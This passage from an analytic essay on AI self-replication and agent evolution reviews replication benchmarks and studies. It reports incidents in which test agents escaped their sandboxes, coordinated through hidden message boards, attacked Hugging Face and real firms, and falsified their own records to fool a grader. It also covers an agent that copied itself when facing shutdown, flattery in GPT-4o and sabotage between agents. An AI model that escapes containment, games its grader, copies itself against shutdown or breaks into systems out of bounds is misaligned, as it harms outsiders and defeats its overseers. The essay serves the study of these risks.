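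Ten trials are too few to estimate rates precisely. Five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent, and nine in ten with anything from 56 to almost 100. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* also criticizes statistical gaps, and describes the copies as running on a separate filesystem, which is much less than escaping to somebody else's computer. Pan and his co-workers had earlier seen an agent copy itself between two computers on a local network, but they moved to a single isolated machine for safety. Even so, the agents were following an order on hardware that the researchers supplied, which is far from the outcome the researchers warn about, in which AI systems could "form an AI species" and collude against people.

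The group's larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, March 2025), gave 32 systems ten trials each at copying themselves to a separate simulated machine that they could already reach. Eleven succeeded at least once. The smallest of these used a model with about 14 billion weights, which can run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10 per cent at that size to 70 per cent at 123 billion weights. Every system that succeeded used a model that scored at least 39 on LiveBench, a test of general ability.

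Part of this apparent threshold may come from how the researchers counted. A system that succeeds one time in ten has a 35 per cent chance of failing all ten trials, so some of the other 21 may have had a weak form of the ability. Long tasks also exaggerate small differences in reliability, as they did for the five releases of the invented agent, so a modest improvement could make copying routine instead of rare.

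In another experiment, the agent was not asked to replicate, but while working on an unrelated task it found signs that people intended to shut it down. Pan and colleagues report cases in which it then copied itself to another machine. This is closer to hostility than copying itself on request, but a few cases do not show that the agent did this regularly.

### What a copy needs in order to last

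Because a copy that stops when the experiment ends leaves no descendants, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a longer sequence of abilities in April 2025. In *RepliBench*, Black, Stickland and colleagues divided replication into obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up copies on other computers, and keeping them running for long periods. They tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families.

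The best of the five, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when only the hardest versions counted. Each score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of single attempts reaches 50 per cent. This is a fair measure when failures have no consequences, but it is too generous when a failed attempt would alert somebody. The models could rent computers and copy weights out of systems with simple protections. They struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and other firms make on new customers, and to set up agents that kept running reliably.

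Black and colleagues concluded that the models posed no credible threat of replicating themselves, although they were improving rapidly. A month earlier, the Fudan group had reported that the ability already existed. The two findings are compatible, because the Fudan agents started with a computer and did not have to pay for it or keep it. Natural selection depends on the whole cycle, including keeping the copies running, so an agent that copies itself perfectly still has a fitness of zero if it loses every copy because it cannot pay the first bill.

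Later results also depend heavily on what a test includes. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark that grades replication by level, distinguishes copying a file on one machine from copying to a neighbouring machine, which is harder and riskier. Eight leading models attempted five tasks each and succeeded in 26 of the 40 combinations, but none got beyond level 2 on either of the benchmark's two scales. According to Live in the Future, the research group Palisade reported in May 2026 that the success rate in its replication tests had risen from 6 to 81 per cent in a year.

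Such percentages don't account for the size of the most capable models, which is a practical obstacle to copying them. Watkins, one of the experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, thinks that self-replication is infeasible at present for anything as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos. Moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic. Watkins worries more about criminals who use agents to speed up the attacks they already make. The objection is good for the largest models but weaker for small ones, which Anthropic tested next.

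### Fifteen television boxes

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published Zhou and Freeman (2026), *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. The study asks whether a model could live on cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and unbranded Android television boxes, which tend to be poorly protected. Press reports ran its findings together, but they came from separate experiments with different models:

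| Question | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can cheap devices run a fairly large model together? | Gemma4-26B-A4B | Yes, on 15 television boxes, very slowly |
| Can a small model get itself running on unfamiliar hardware? | Qwen3.5-9B | On 8 of 9 types |
| Can a model spread through a simplified test network? | GLM-5.2 | To all 8 simulated devices in 4 of 5 trials |

The boxes cost about $55 each, or roughly $825 for the set. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) gives their speed as 0.39 tokens a second. At that rate, a model needs about 43 minutes to write 1,000 tokens, and an agent that wrote 500 tokens at each of 30 steps would take nearly 11 hours to finish a copy, even if it made no mistakes. Zhou and Freeman therefore expect such a replicator to have a doubling time of days.

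The hardware types in the middle row included small Nvidia boards, Apple computers and a powerful graphics card, as TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* reports. Adapting to them matters because a conventional worm works only on the kinds of machine its author prepared it for. But getting a model to run on a device is a different skill from reaching that device.

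GLM-5.2 spread from device to device, but it is not one of the small models that cheap devices could run. According to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, it was the only model with public weights to complete that test. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. The test network also lacked a login check, so the researchers call these results an upper bound. Four successes in five trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 28 per cent. Saxton quotes the researchers' summary: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

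Saxton then tried a model much smaller than Anthropic's, Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights, on the cheap computer that runs part of his house. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules, but then reported switching on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist. This was one evening's trial of a small model, but it illustrates the kind of mistake that would break a long chain of steps.

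Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance in the simplified tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators may become possible soon afterwards. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, makes the stronger prediction that small models will replicate autonomously by the end of the year. A small model that spread through the same test network before January would confirm the projection, but it would have faced no login check and no owner trying to remove it. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* repeats the researchers' caveat that they have not demonstrated autonomous spread across real household devices.

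Others question how new the danger is. Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, says it is less novel than it seems, and computer worms have copied themselves for decades. In *A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI*, alexwasburne argues that most tools since obsidian blades have replicated through people, much as Butler's red clover reproduces through the bumblebee. An AI replicator would not need people to copy it, as the blade did, and could figure out an unfamiliar device on its own, which an ordinary worm cannot do.

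### When a population of copies would grow

Whether a slow replicator spreads depends on how quickly people remove it. Suppose that a population of copies would double every D days if nobody interfered, and that a copy runs for L days on average before somebody removes it. Each copy then produces new ones at a rate of 0.69/D a day, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, and disappears at a rate of 1/L a day. Starting from N₀ copies, the number after t days is:

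N = N₀ × e^((0.69/D − 1/L) × t)

The population shrinks if removal is faster than copying, which happens when:

L < D/0.69

For a doubling time of three days, the limit is about 4.3 days. Small differences on either side of it soon matter, as a population that starts with 1,000 copies shows:

| Average life of a copy | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|
| No removal | about 1,000,000 |
| 10 days | about 51,000 |
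| 6 days | about 6,900 |
| 4.3 days | about 1,000 |
| 3 days | about 50 |

A few long-lived copies can raise the average lifespan enough for the population to grow. Suppose people remove nine in ten copies after one day, but the tenth stays on a forgotten device for 40 days. The average lifespan is then 4.9 days, and the population grows even though most copies last only a day. If people reached the forgotten devices after 30 days instead, the average would fall to 3.9 days and the population would shrink. None of this requires evolution. If some copies also sought out forgotten devices and passed on the habit, selection would make the problem worse, as it did with the inconspicuous copies in the earlier example.

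Keeping the average lifetime of copies below 4.3 days would be hard on cheap household devices, because few people inspect a television box that still works. Cybernews reports that Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), included more than 1.8 million Android devices in 2025. If each copy of a model needed 15 such devices, the botnet could hold 120,000 copies. Starting from one copy and doubling every three days without interference, the model would fill the botnet in about 51 days and then have no room for more copies.

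Replicators must trade speed against stealth, which gives defenders one advantage, TechRadar reports from Anthropic's study. A model that copies itself to new devices sends several gigabytes to each, and a model split across many devices produces unusual traffic between them. A replicator could attract less attention by sending less data, but its doubling time would then be longer, giving people more time to remove each copy, which they do best by starting early. AISI thinks the consequences of autonomous replication could range from something like a very persistent spam bot to costly cyberattacks, and warns that they may be especially hard to reverse.

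### Agents made of a few text files

An agent does not need to copy its language model to reproduce. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that attracted intense interest from late January 2026, sends its requests to a model that a company runs elsewhere. *Personality Self-Replicators* reports that the files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes. The rest is software anyone can download. If an agent copied those files to a rented server and started the software there, it would have produced a new agent with the same instructions, memories and manner.

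The difference in size is enormous. At 10 megabits a second, a slow home connection, and assuming that the smaller models are compressed to half a byte per weight, copying takes roughly this long:

| What the agent copies | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Text files of an OpenClaw agent | 50 kilobytes | 0.04 seconds |
| A model with 9 billion weights | 4.5 gigabytes | 1 hour |
| A model with 26 billion weights | 13 gigabytes | 3 hours |
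| An uncompressed model with 500 billion weights | 1 terabyte | 9 days |

Text-defined agents also avoid the mistakes that small models make, because they can use the most capable models on the market. For these reasons, *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that they will become a problem sooner than models that copy their own weights, although it credits RepliBench with identifying the danger first.

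They are also easier to stop, because each one depends on a host, a model provider and usually a source of money. Any of the three can cut it off, if somebody notices it among the many agents doing legitimate work. An agent might move to another provider or to a model with public weights, so no single company could be sure of ending the problem. The essay compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses, which make people lose money, time and trust but don't endanger civilisation. Such malware can still be hard to eradicate. In 2021 the authorities of eight countries seized servers and made arrests to shut down the malware Emotet, but it was spreading again within a year.

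The essay is an argument about what could happen. In its clearest example, which is harmless, a user asks her agent to copy itself to a server, and it does so while she sleeps. The essay suggests testing whether agents can pay for their own hosting, whether they can keep running for a week, and how often they would try to do either unasked. The last measurement matters most for judging whether such agents are hostile, because a user who orders a copy has not lost control of anything.

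### Whether notes count as inheritance

An agent that copies its weights unchanged produces no more variation for selection to act on than an ordinary computer worm does. An agent defined by text files does vary, because it adds to its own files as it works. *Personality Self-Replicators* counts any such addition as a mutation and predicts that the agents that spread best will leave the largest number of altered descendants.

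Like the evolvable AI that the PNAS paper describes, these agents can inherit what their predecessors learned and borrow passages from one another's files. Most changes to the files do no damage, because a language model can follow instructions in almost any wording.

The weak point is fidelity. Agents summarise their notes, rewrite them and sometimes get them wrong, so a useful passage may not survive for long. Suppose that a note lets an agent leave a fraction s more copies than its rivals do, and that a share q of those copies keep the note intact. While the note is rare, its share of the population grows only if:

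(1 + s) × q > 1

A note that gives agents a 10 per cent advantage in being copied will still become rarer if one copy in ten loses it, since 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99. With perfect copying, the same note would spread. Plain text files can be copied perfectly, so notes would be lost mainly when agents edit their own memories. A habit of leaving inherited notes unchanged could therefore spread along with whatever the notes contain.

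Better performance from one generation to the next would not prove that selection was at work. A single line of agents, each with a longer file of advice than the last, could improve for a long time without any rivals. To show heritable variation in Darwin's sense, researchers could start several lines with different advice files, check whether the descendants of successful agents also did well, and then swap the files between lines. If success moved with the files, the files would be the inherited material. Researchers would also need to let the more successful agents leave more copies, since variation drives evolution by selection only if it affects the number of copies.

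Even then, agents with changing notes would share a model that changed only when somebody replaced it. If a provider trained its model to refuse to help with unauthorised copying, every agent using that model would change on the same day, whatever its notes contained, which has no parallel in bacteria. This control disappears if the agents run a model with public weights on unmonitored machines, so the slow progress of small models matters for text-defined agents too.

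### Rivalry

Agents can interfere with one another even if nobody tells them to compete. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a red-team test, which is a deliberate search for harmful behaviour. Claude agents with overlapping work sabotaged one another in the test, even deploying self-replicating malware.

The argument from goals gives one reason to expect this. An agent that has to finish a job on a shared system does better if nothing undoes its changes, and a second agent working there may well undo them. The Fudan agents did something similar on a smaller scale when they killed programs that conflicted with the copies they were trying to start, and neither case requires a wish to outlive rivals.

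For selection, it matters whether sabotage affects how many copies an agent leaves. Suppose that agents work in pairs on a shared system, and that people copy them in proportion to how often they finish their jobs. These invented rates show how often an agent finishes:

| | Partner leaves it alone | Partner sabotages it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent leaves its partner alone | 70% | 10% |
| Agent sabotages its partner | 90% | 30% |

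A saboteur does better than a peaceful agent whoever its partner is, so saboteurs take over. Once they have, every agent finishes 30 per cent of its jobs instead of 70. A company that owned all the agents would lose more than half its output and would have a strong reason to intervene. If each agent belonged to a different company, the first owner to switch to a peaceful agent would be worse off.

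Intervening early is much easier. While almost every agent is peaceful, saboteurs finish 90 per cent of their jobs and peaceful agents finish 70 per cent, so the owners can keep saboteurs from spreading by removing 22 per cent of them in each generation. Once almost every agent is a saboteur, peaceful agents finish only 10 per cent of their jobs, and the owners must remove 67 per cent of the saboteurs to give the peaceful agents a chance.

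Anthropic's test shows that current agents are capable of the conduct in the bottom row of the table. Whether that conduct would spread depends on what the agents' owners reward and how closely they monitor them. Cooperation among agents would not necessarily protect people, since OpenAI's agents carried out an attack together in July 2026.

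## What AI systems have done in real networks and markets

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Nobody had directed the agents to Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could break into software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. Each agent was given a program and had to exploit a known flaw in it to obtain a secret string, called a flag. The instructions ruled out other methods. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another and from the internet. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

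Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent cannot be solved using the specified flaw.

### How the agents found one another

The attack followed two months of smaller incidents. On 8 May, during training, an agent had a spreadsheet task that needed files it could not access. It tried to reach the internet through an internal store of software packages, one of the few services open to it. The attempt failed but left a file in the store. Four days later, an agent in another training run left a note there asking other agents to upload a file it needed. By 26 May, agents were exchanging information through such notes and had reached the internet. In late June they gained administrator access to the store, and on 4 July they overloaded it until it stopped working. OpenAI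 switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages, and resumed its tests on 7 July. But it had trained the research model while the notes and the route to the internet were available.

The next day, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages in folder names, and asked for help. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used about 1,300 transcripts and the messages themselves to reconstruct what followed. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the scenario about Alex, and Hjalmar Wijk work at METR, which tests AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt is at Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test joined this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

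One agent with a large remaining budget gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed work on to others. The agents developed rules for claiming tasks and vetoing plans. They started signing their messages cryptographically after some agents impersonated others.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results would help the other agents. We would not expect this from Hendrycks' argument about selfish agents, and Omohundro's chess robot would have resisted being switched off. However, many of the volunteers had little budget left or thought they had already disqualified themselves, and a machine that can no longer finish its task has no task-related reason to keep running.

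On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed on the internet. Early the next day it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and hundreds of other agents joined within hours. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the board took part, and the total reached about 700. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its network and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

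Most of the agents stopped suddenly on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. It disclosed the attack three days later without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were involved, and announced this the next day.

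### What the agents were looking for

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Most did not simply submit it, because they had read a paper about the test and expected a grader to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. Much of their later work went into trying to fool this grader, and some agents learned to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contain small trials of these techniques.

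Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The scorer seemed to be the main reason for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30.

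The agents were trying to fool a grader that, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, did not exist. OpenAI's scoring apparently did not use the transcripts, so the agents could have got full marks on the first night by submitting the flags they had calculated.

OpenAI instead describes the motive as finding solutions online. Most of the 100 agents had both reasons, so the accounts are compatible, but the evidence for ranking one reason above the other is weak. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, to classify the reasons, and did not have time to check its work carefully. They also noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

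The agents harmed outsiders in pursuit of a score. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

### Whether this was hostile

A system can be hostile if its goals regularly lead it to act against people's interests or control, even if it isn't trying to break things. The agents acted against both, and many noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent did refuse to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. Only a handful considered alerting people, and none did.

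It is harder to show that the conduct was regular. The 700 attackers were reading one another's messages, and most joined after others had already succeeded, so they are more like one event than 700 independent trials.

Comparing the tasks provides better evidence. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as any other task. The agents went beyond what was permitted mostly when they could not succeed otherwise, much like the agent in the earlier example that disables its off switch only when a shutdown would interrupt its work. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board, so the extra time that agents spend on hard tasks may explain part of the difference.

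The research model therefore seems to have been hostile in this narrow sense, at least under these conditions. OpenAI reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. If so, it is misleading to call a model hostile without saying what instructions and software it had.

OpenAI also reviewed its training records and found that cheating, probing of out-of-bounds systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had all increased during training runs that contributed to the research model. Some of this conduct had earned rewards. One agent, asked to recreate a hidden program by testing its responses, found a way to copy the original and scored well. Another had to set the time on a social media post, but the website had no option for this, so the agent took full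 control of its computer and changed the time that way.

This resembles what happened in the reward-hacking experiments, except that nobody designed it. It is the best evidence so far that small, rewarded faults can lead to serious harm outside a laboratory. But OpenAI was also making the model more persistent and better at working with other agents, and either change could have contributed. To separate the causes, OpenAI would have to train the same model again without rewarding the cheating.

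### Techniques that outlived their inventors

None of these agents reproduced, but their techniques spread. At least three agents seem to have discovered ways to falsify their records that no others adopted. The method that spread came from an agent that posted it as a ready-to-use package. Other agents copied it, and within two days some had developed two better versions.

The techniques were copied, they varied, and some succeeded more than others, so selection could act on them even though it did not act on the agents. Selection favoured techniques that helped with cheating and were easy to copy. This happened over a few days among agents that shared a purpose, which is very different from an ecosystem of competing machines.

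On 19 July, agents running another research model, which OpenAI had trained differently, found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator access. The second model did not have to rediscover what the first had learned, so a company that replaces a misbehaving model may also need to clean up whatever that model left behind.

### Why three sets of tests give different rates

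After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Across six of them, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude's instructions wrongly described its environment as a simulation without internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the tests.

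Four of the six runs involved a fictional company whose name matched a real web address. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, so it attacked the real company and got into a database. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real and continued anyway.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real computers downloaded and ran. Publishing it required an account, which required an email address, which at first seemed to require a phone number. Mythos tried several ways to get money for a phone number before finding an email provider that did not require one. Omohundro predicted that a machine with a modest goal would look for resources in this way. Mythos had noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, but it persuaded itself that the internet was not real, partly because the date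 on the computers was 2026.

The third model, which Anthropic has not released, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

In late July AISI ran 122 trials of its own and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across ten of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that the trials covered seven models, and that in the most serious case an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes AISI's statement that the attempts failed and caused no known harm. AISI was uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people.

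| | OpenAI's July tests | Anthropic's review | AISI's trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | tens of thousands | 141,006 | 122 |
| Runs with the conduct | about 700 | 6 | 10 |
| Rate | a few per cent at most | 0.004% | 8.2% |
| What counts | taking part in the attack | breaking into a real organisation | any unsanctioned action on the live internet |
| Internet access | blocked, but agents got round the block | open by mistake | open on purpose |

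AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, but AISI counted attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. If AISI had done the same, its figure would apparently have been zero out of 122, which is compatible with any true rate up to about 2.5 per cent.

The totals also differ because AISI counted only runs of the challenges in which the trouble occurred, while Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, even if it had little reason to try. If only 75 of those 141,006 runs combined an open connection with a target that Claude could not reach in the intended way, six break-ins in those 75 runs would be 8 per cent, about the same as AISI's figure. The results also depend on the mix of models, since one model accounts for nearly all of AISI's cases. A company cannot use any of these rates to estimate how often an agent would misbehave in ordinary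 office work.

### Failures of security and task design

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because Claude was looking for the flag as instructed and had false information about where it was. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages from other agents. The security writer Bruce Schneier uses the term "genie behavior", which suggests a badly worded wish, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

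Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, for instance, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test and decided they did not need to stop it.

Ordinary security failings also contributed to incidents in India. In October 2026 India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced that AI models under test had read confidential records in the live systems of Indian organisations. The Indian Express' *Bypassing firewalls, AI agents accessed data of Indian firms* reports that the models used credentials that people had left exposed in places such as public code. CERT-In recommends that developers define which systems each task covers and automatically stop a run if the agent contacts a system belonging to anyone else. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI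 Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for dealing with rogue agents, from preparation to reporting, five days after CERT-In's announcement.

Better security would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but the security hole that let an agent out does not explain why it tried to get out. The agents knew that the company was out of bounds, and Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real. Impossible tasks also occur outside tests, since employers give out work that depends on missing files or contradictory instructions.

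Even a large reduction in risk may not be enough when agents attempt many tasks. For example, if 3 per cent of agents attacked outside systems when a task was impossible, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 300 attacks in every million impossible tasks. Developers therefore have reason both to contain their models and to change what the models do when they get stuck. A model that reported that its task was impossible and stopped would have been harmless even in OpenAI's badly sealed environment.

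### Flattery and the survival of GPT-4o

Unlike agents in a test, commercial chatbots spread because customers like them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened its safeguards against flattery. Users in trials had seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI had released it even though some expert testers felt it was slightly off.

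The first half of this episode supports Hendrycks, who expected selection to favour systems that only seem useful. The second half supports Boudry and Friederich's claim that AI systems are domesticated, because people noticed the fault and removed the variant within days. But flattery was easy to notice, and a subtler trait that raised users' ratings might have stayed.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Some users protested that they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. It also made GPT-5 warmer in response to complaints. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite more protests, after announcing that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

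Users' attachment kept the model in ChatGPT for about six months longer and somewhat influenced its successor. This fits the prediction that systems which are hard to switch off will last longer, but customers can also save a product that has no goals. When Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, protests brought the old one back in less than three months.

To show that GPT-4o's manner benefited the model at its users' expense, researchers would need evidence that it harmed the people who wanted to keep the model. They could randomly assign users to a warmer or a cooler version, then compare how long people used each one with how well they were doing months later. If users stayed with the warmer version longer and also did better, its popularity would be an ordinary commercial success.

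### Personas that users copied

*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay Adele Lopez published in September 2025, collects public posts by people whose chatbots, most often GPT-4o, had taken on personas that talked about spirals, awakening and AI consciousness. Some users posted prompts, which Lopez calls seeds, to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Others saved texts that she calls spores, from which they could recreate a particular persona in a new conversation or on another company's model.

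The users did the copying. The texts varied, and some presumably attracted more imitators than others. If personas that urged people to copy them spread further for that reason, this would be natural selection for a trait that benefits the persona, whether or not it benefits the user.

But similar personas can also appear without any copying, because millions of people were talking to the same model. Suppose that 1,000 users each get such a persona independently, and that every persona leads to half a new one on average through copied texts. The total is:

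1,000 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2,000

Half of the personas would be copies, but they would die out if new ones stopped appearing independently. They could keep spreading by themselves only if each one led to more than one new persona on average. We can't tell from a collection of posts which situation we are in, because it leaves out people who tried a seed and got nothing, or who never posted.

Researchers could give the seeds and neutral texts of the same length to fresh copies of several models, and count how often each text produced a persona that asked the user to pass it on. They would also need to follow the users, because a persona that people enjoy sharing and that does them no harm is not a parasite.

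### Incidents that nobody reports

The incidents on record are those that somebody noticed and chose to disclose. None of the affected Indian organisations had detected the intrusions, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026), and CERT-In learned of them from the AI companies. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's review had also noticed nothing, and Anthropic had yet to reach the third when it published. A company that never searches its records will have nothing to report, so the most careful developers may appear to have the worst-behaved models.

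Case reports also lack comparison groups. In Anthropic's review, each model faced a different scenario. Only the newest model stopped after recognising a real target, which might mean that newer models are safer, but Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. After the first two announcements, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that they "do not establish an industry pattern". As lists of incidents have grown, coincidence has become less likely, but they still don't include the number of runs that passed without trouble. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, which would help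 to establish causes.

The published reports often leave out what such investigators would need. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes a list of 59 incidents compiled by Manifold Security, an AI security company. Only 24 per cent of the reports fully explained the root cause, and 12 per cent gave the exact model and version. The median delay between an incident's first action and its disclosure was 70 days.

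Such a delay makes any count of recent incidents too low. Manifold's list runs to 30 October 2026. If half of all incidents take more than 70 days to become public, the list would contain no more than about half of those that began after 21 August. A graph of incidents by month could therefore show a fall in the autumn even if incidents were becoming more common.

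## Measured trends and expert forecasts

When the hypothetical agent's accuracy on each step of a 50-step task rose from 90 to 99 per cent, its chance of finishing the task rose from about 0.5 per cent to about 60 per cent. Someone who measured its accuracy on single steps could have predicted that jump.

The same arithmetic gives the length of task that an agent would finish half the time:

| Errors per step | Success on 50 steps | Length of task finished half the time |
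|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 5% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 2.5% | 28% | 27 steps |
| 1.25% | 53% | 55 steps |

Each time the error rate halves, the length in the last column roughly doubles. Task length therefore grows at a steady rate while success on one fixed task rises sharply.

Small tests make the rise look even more sudden. If an agent succeeds once in every 200 attempts on average, a tester needs about 600 attempts to be 95 per cent sure of seeing at least one success.

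### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at Google and elsewhere, argued that language models acquire some abilities unpredictably. It called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones lack it, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On tasks such as adding three-digit numbers, scores stayed close to zero as models grew, then rose steeply beyond a certain size. If dangerous abilities arrived like this, tests of one model would give little warning about the next.

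A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. When they marked GPT-3's arithmetic as right or wrong, ability seemed to appear suddenly, but when they counted how many digits were wrong, it improved smoothly as the models got larger. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. They also made image-recognition networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

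Their reply explains many of the jumps, but the harsh scoring rule is sometimes the one that matters. A nearly correct answer to a sum may be useful, but an attempt to steal data gets nothing if it fails at the last step. Schaeffer's argument therefore helps only if testers identify and score the intermediate steps before models can complete the whole task. AISI did this when it split replication into 20 families of tasks. Abilities that nobody has broken down in this way are still hard to predict from smaller models, much as Wei and colleagues described. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a later survey, also treats such abilities as hard to predict.

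Karnofsky (2025) points out in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that AI no longer has the stable, well-understood limits it had a decade ago, so risks that nobody can observe today might become important soon. If governments wait until a risk is well understood, it could already be too high.

### How often technologies advance in jumps

The research group AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 trends in other technologies, such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). The group measured each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it was worth. Ten events, including the atomic bomb, were clearly worth more than a century. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful.

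Another was the *Great Eastern*, the steamship Butler used as his example of how far machines had come. The size of a jump depends on what people expected beforehand. The ship was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship sizes if we assume steady or exponential growth, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if we extend the accelerating growth of warships.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is the closest historical match to the 50-step task. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further every year since 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles. In 1919 Alcock and Brown made the crossing at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace thinks anyone following the range and speed of rockets could similarly have predicted the jump that came with intercontinental missiles.

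About a third of the trends contained at least one of these large jumps. That share overstates how common they are, because AI Impacts chose many of its cases after someone suggested they might be discontinuous. *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a lower estimate, based on a separate list of 50 technologies. It finds 12 big jumps and, on the writer's guess that a third of them would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, estimates a rate of four in 50, or 8 per cent. The writer suspects that even this is too high.

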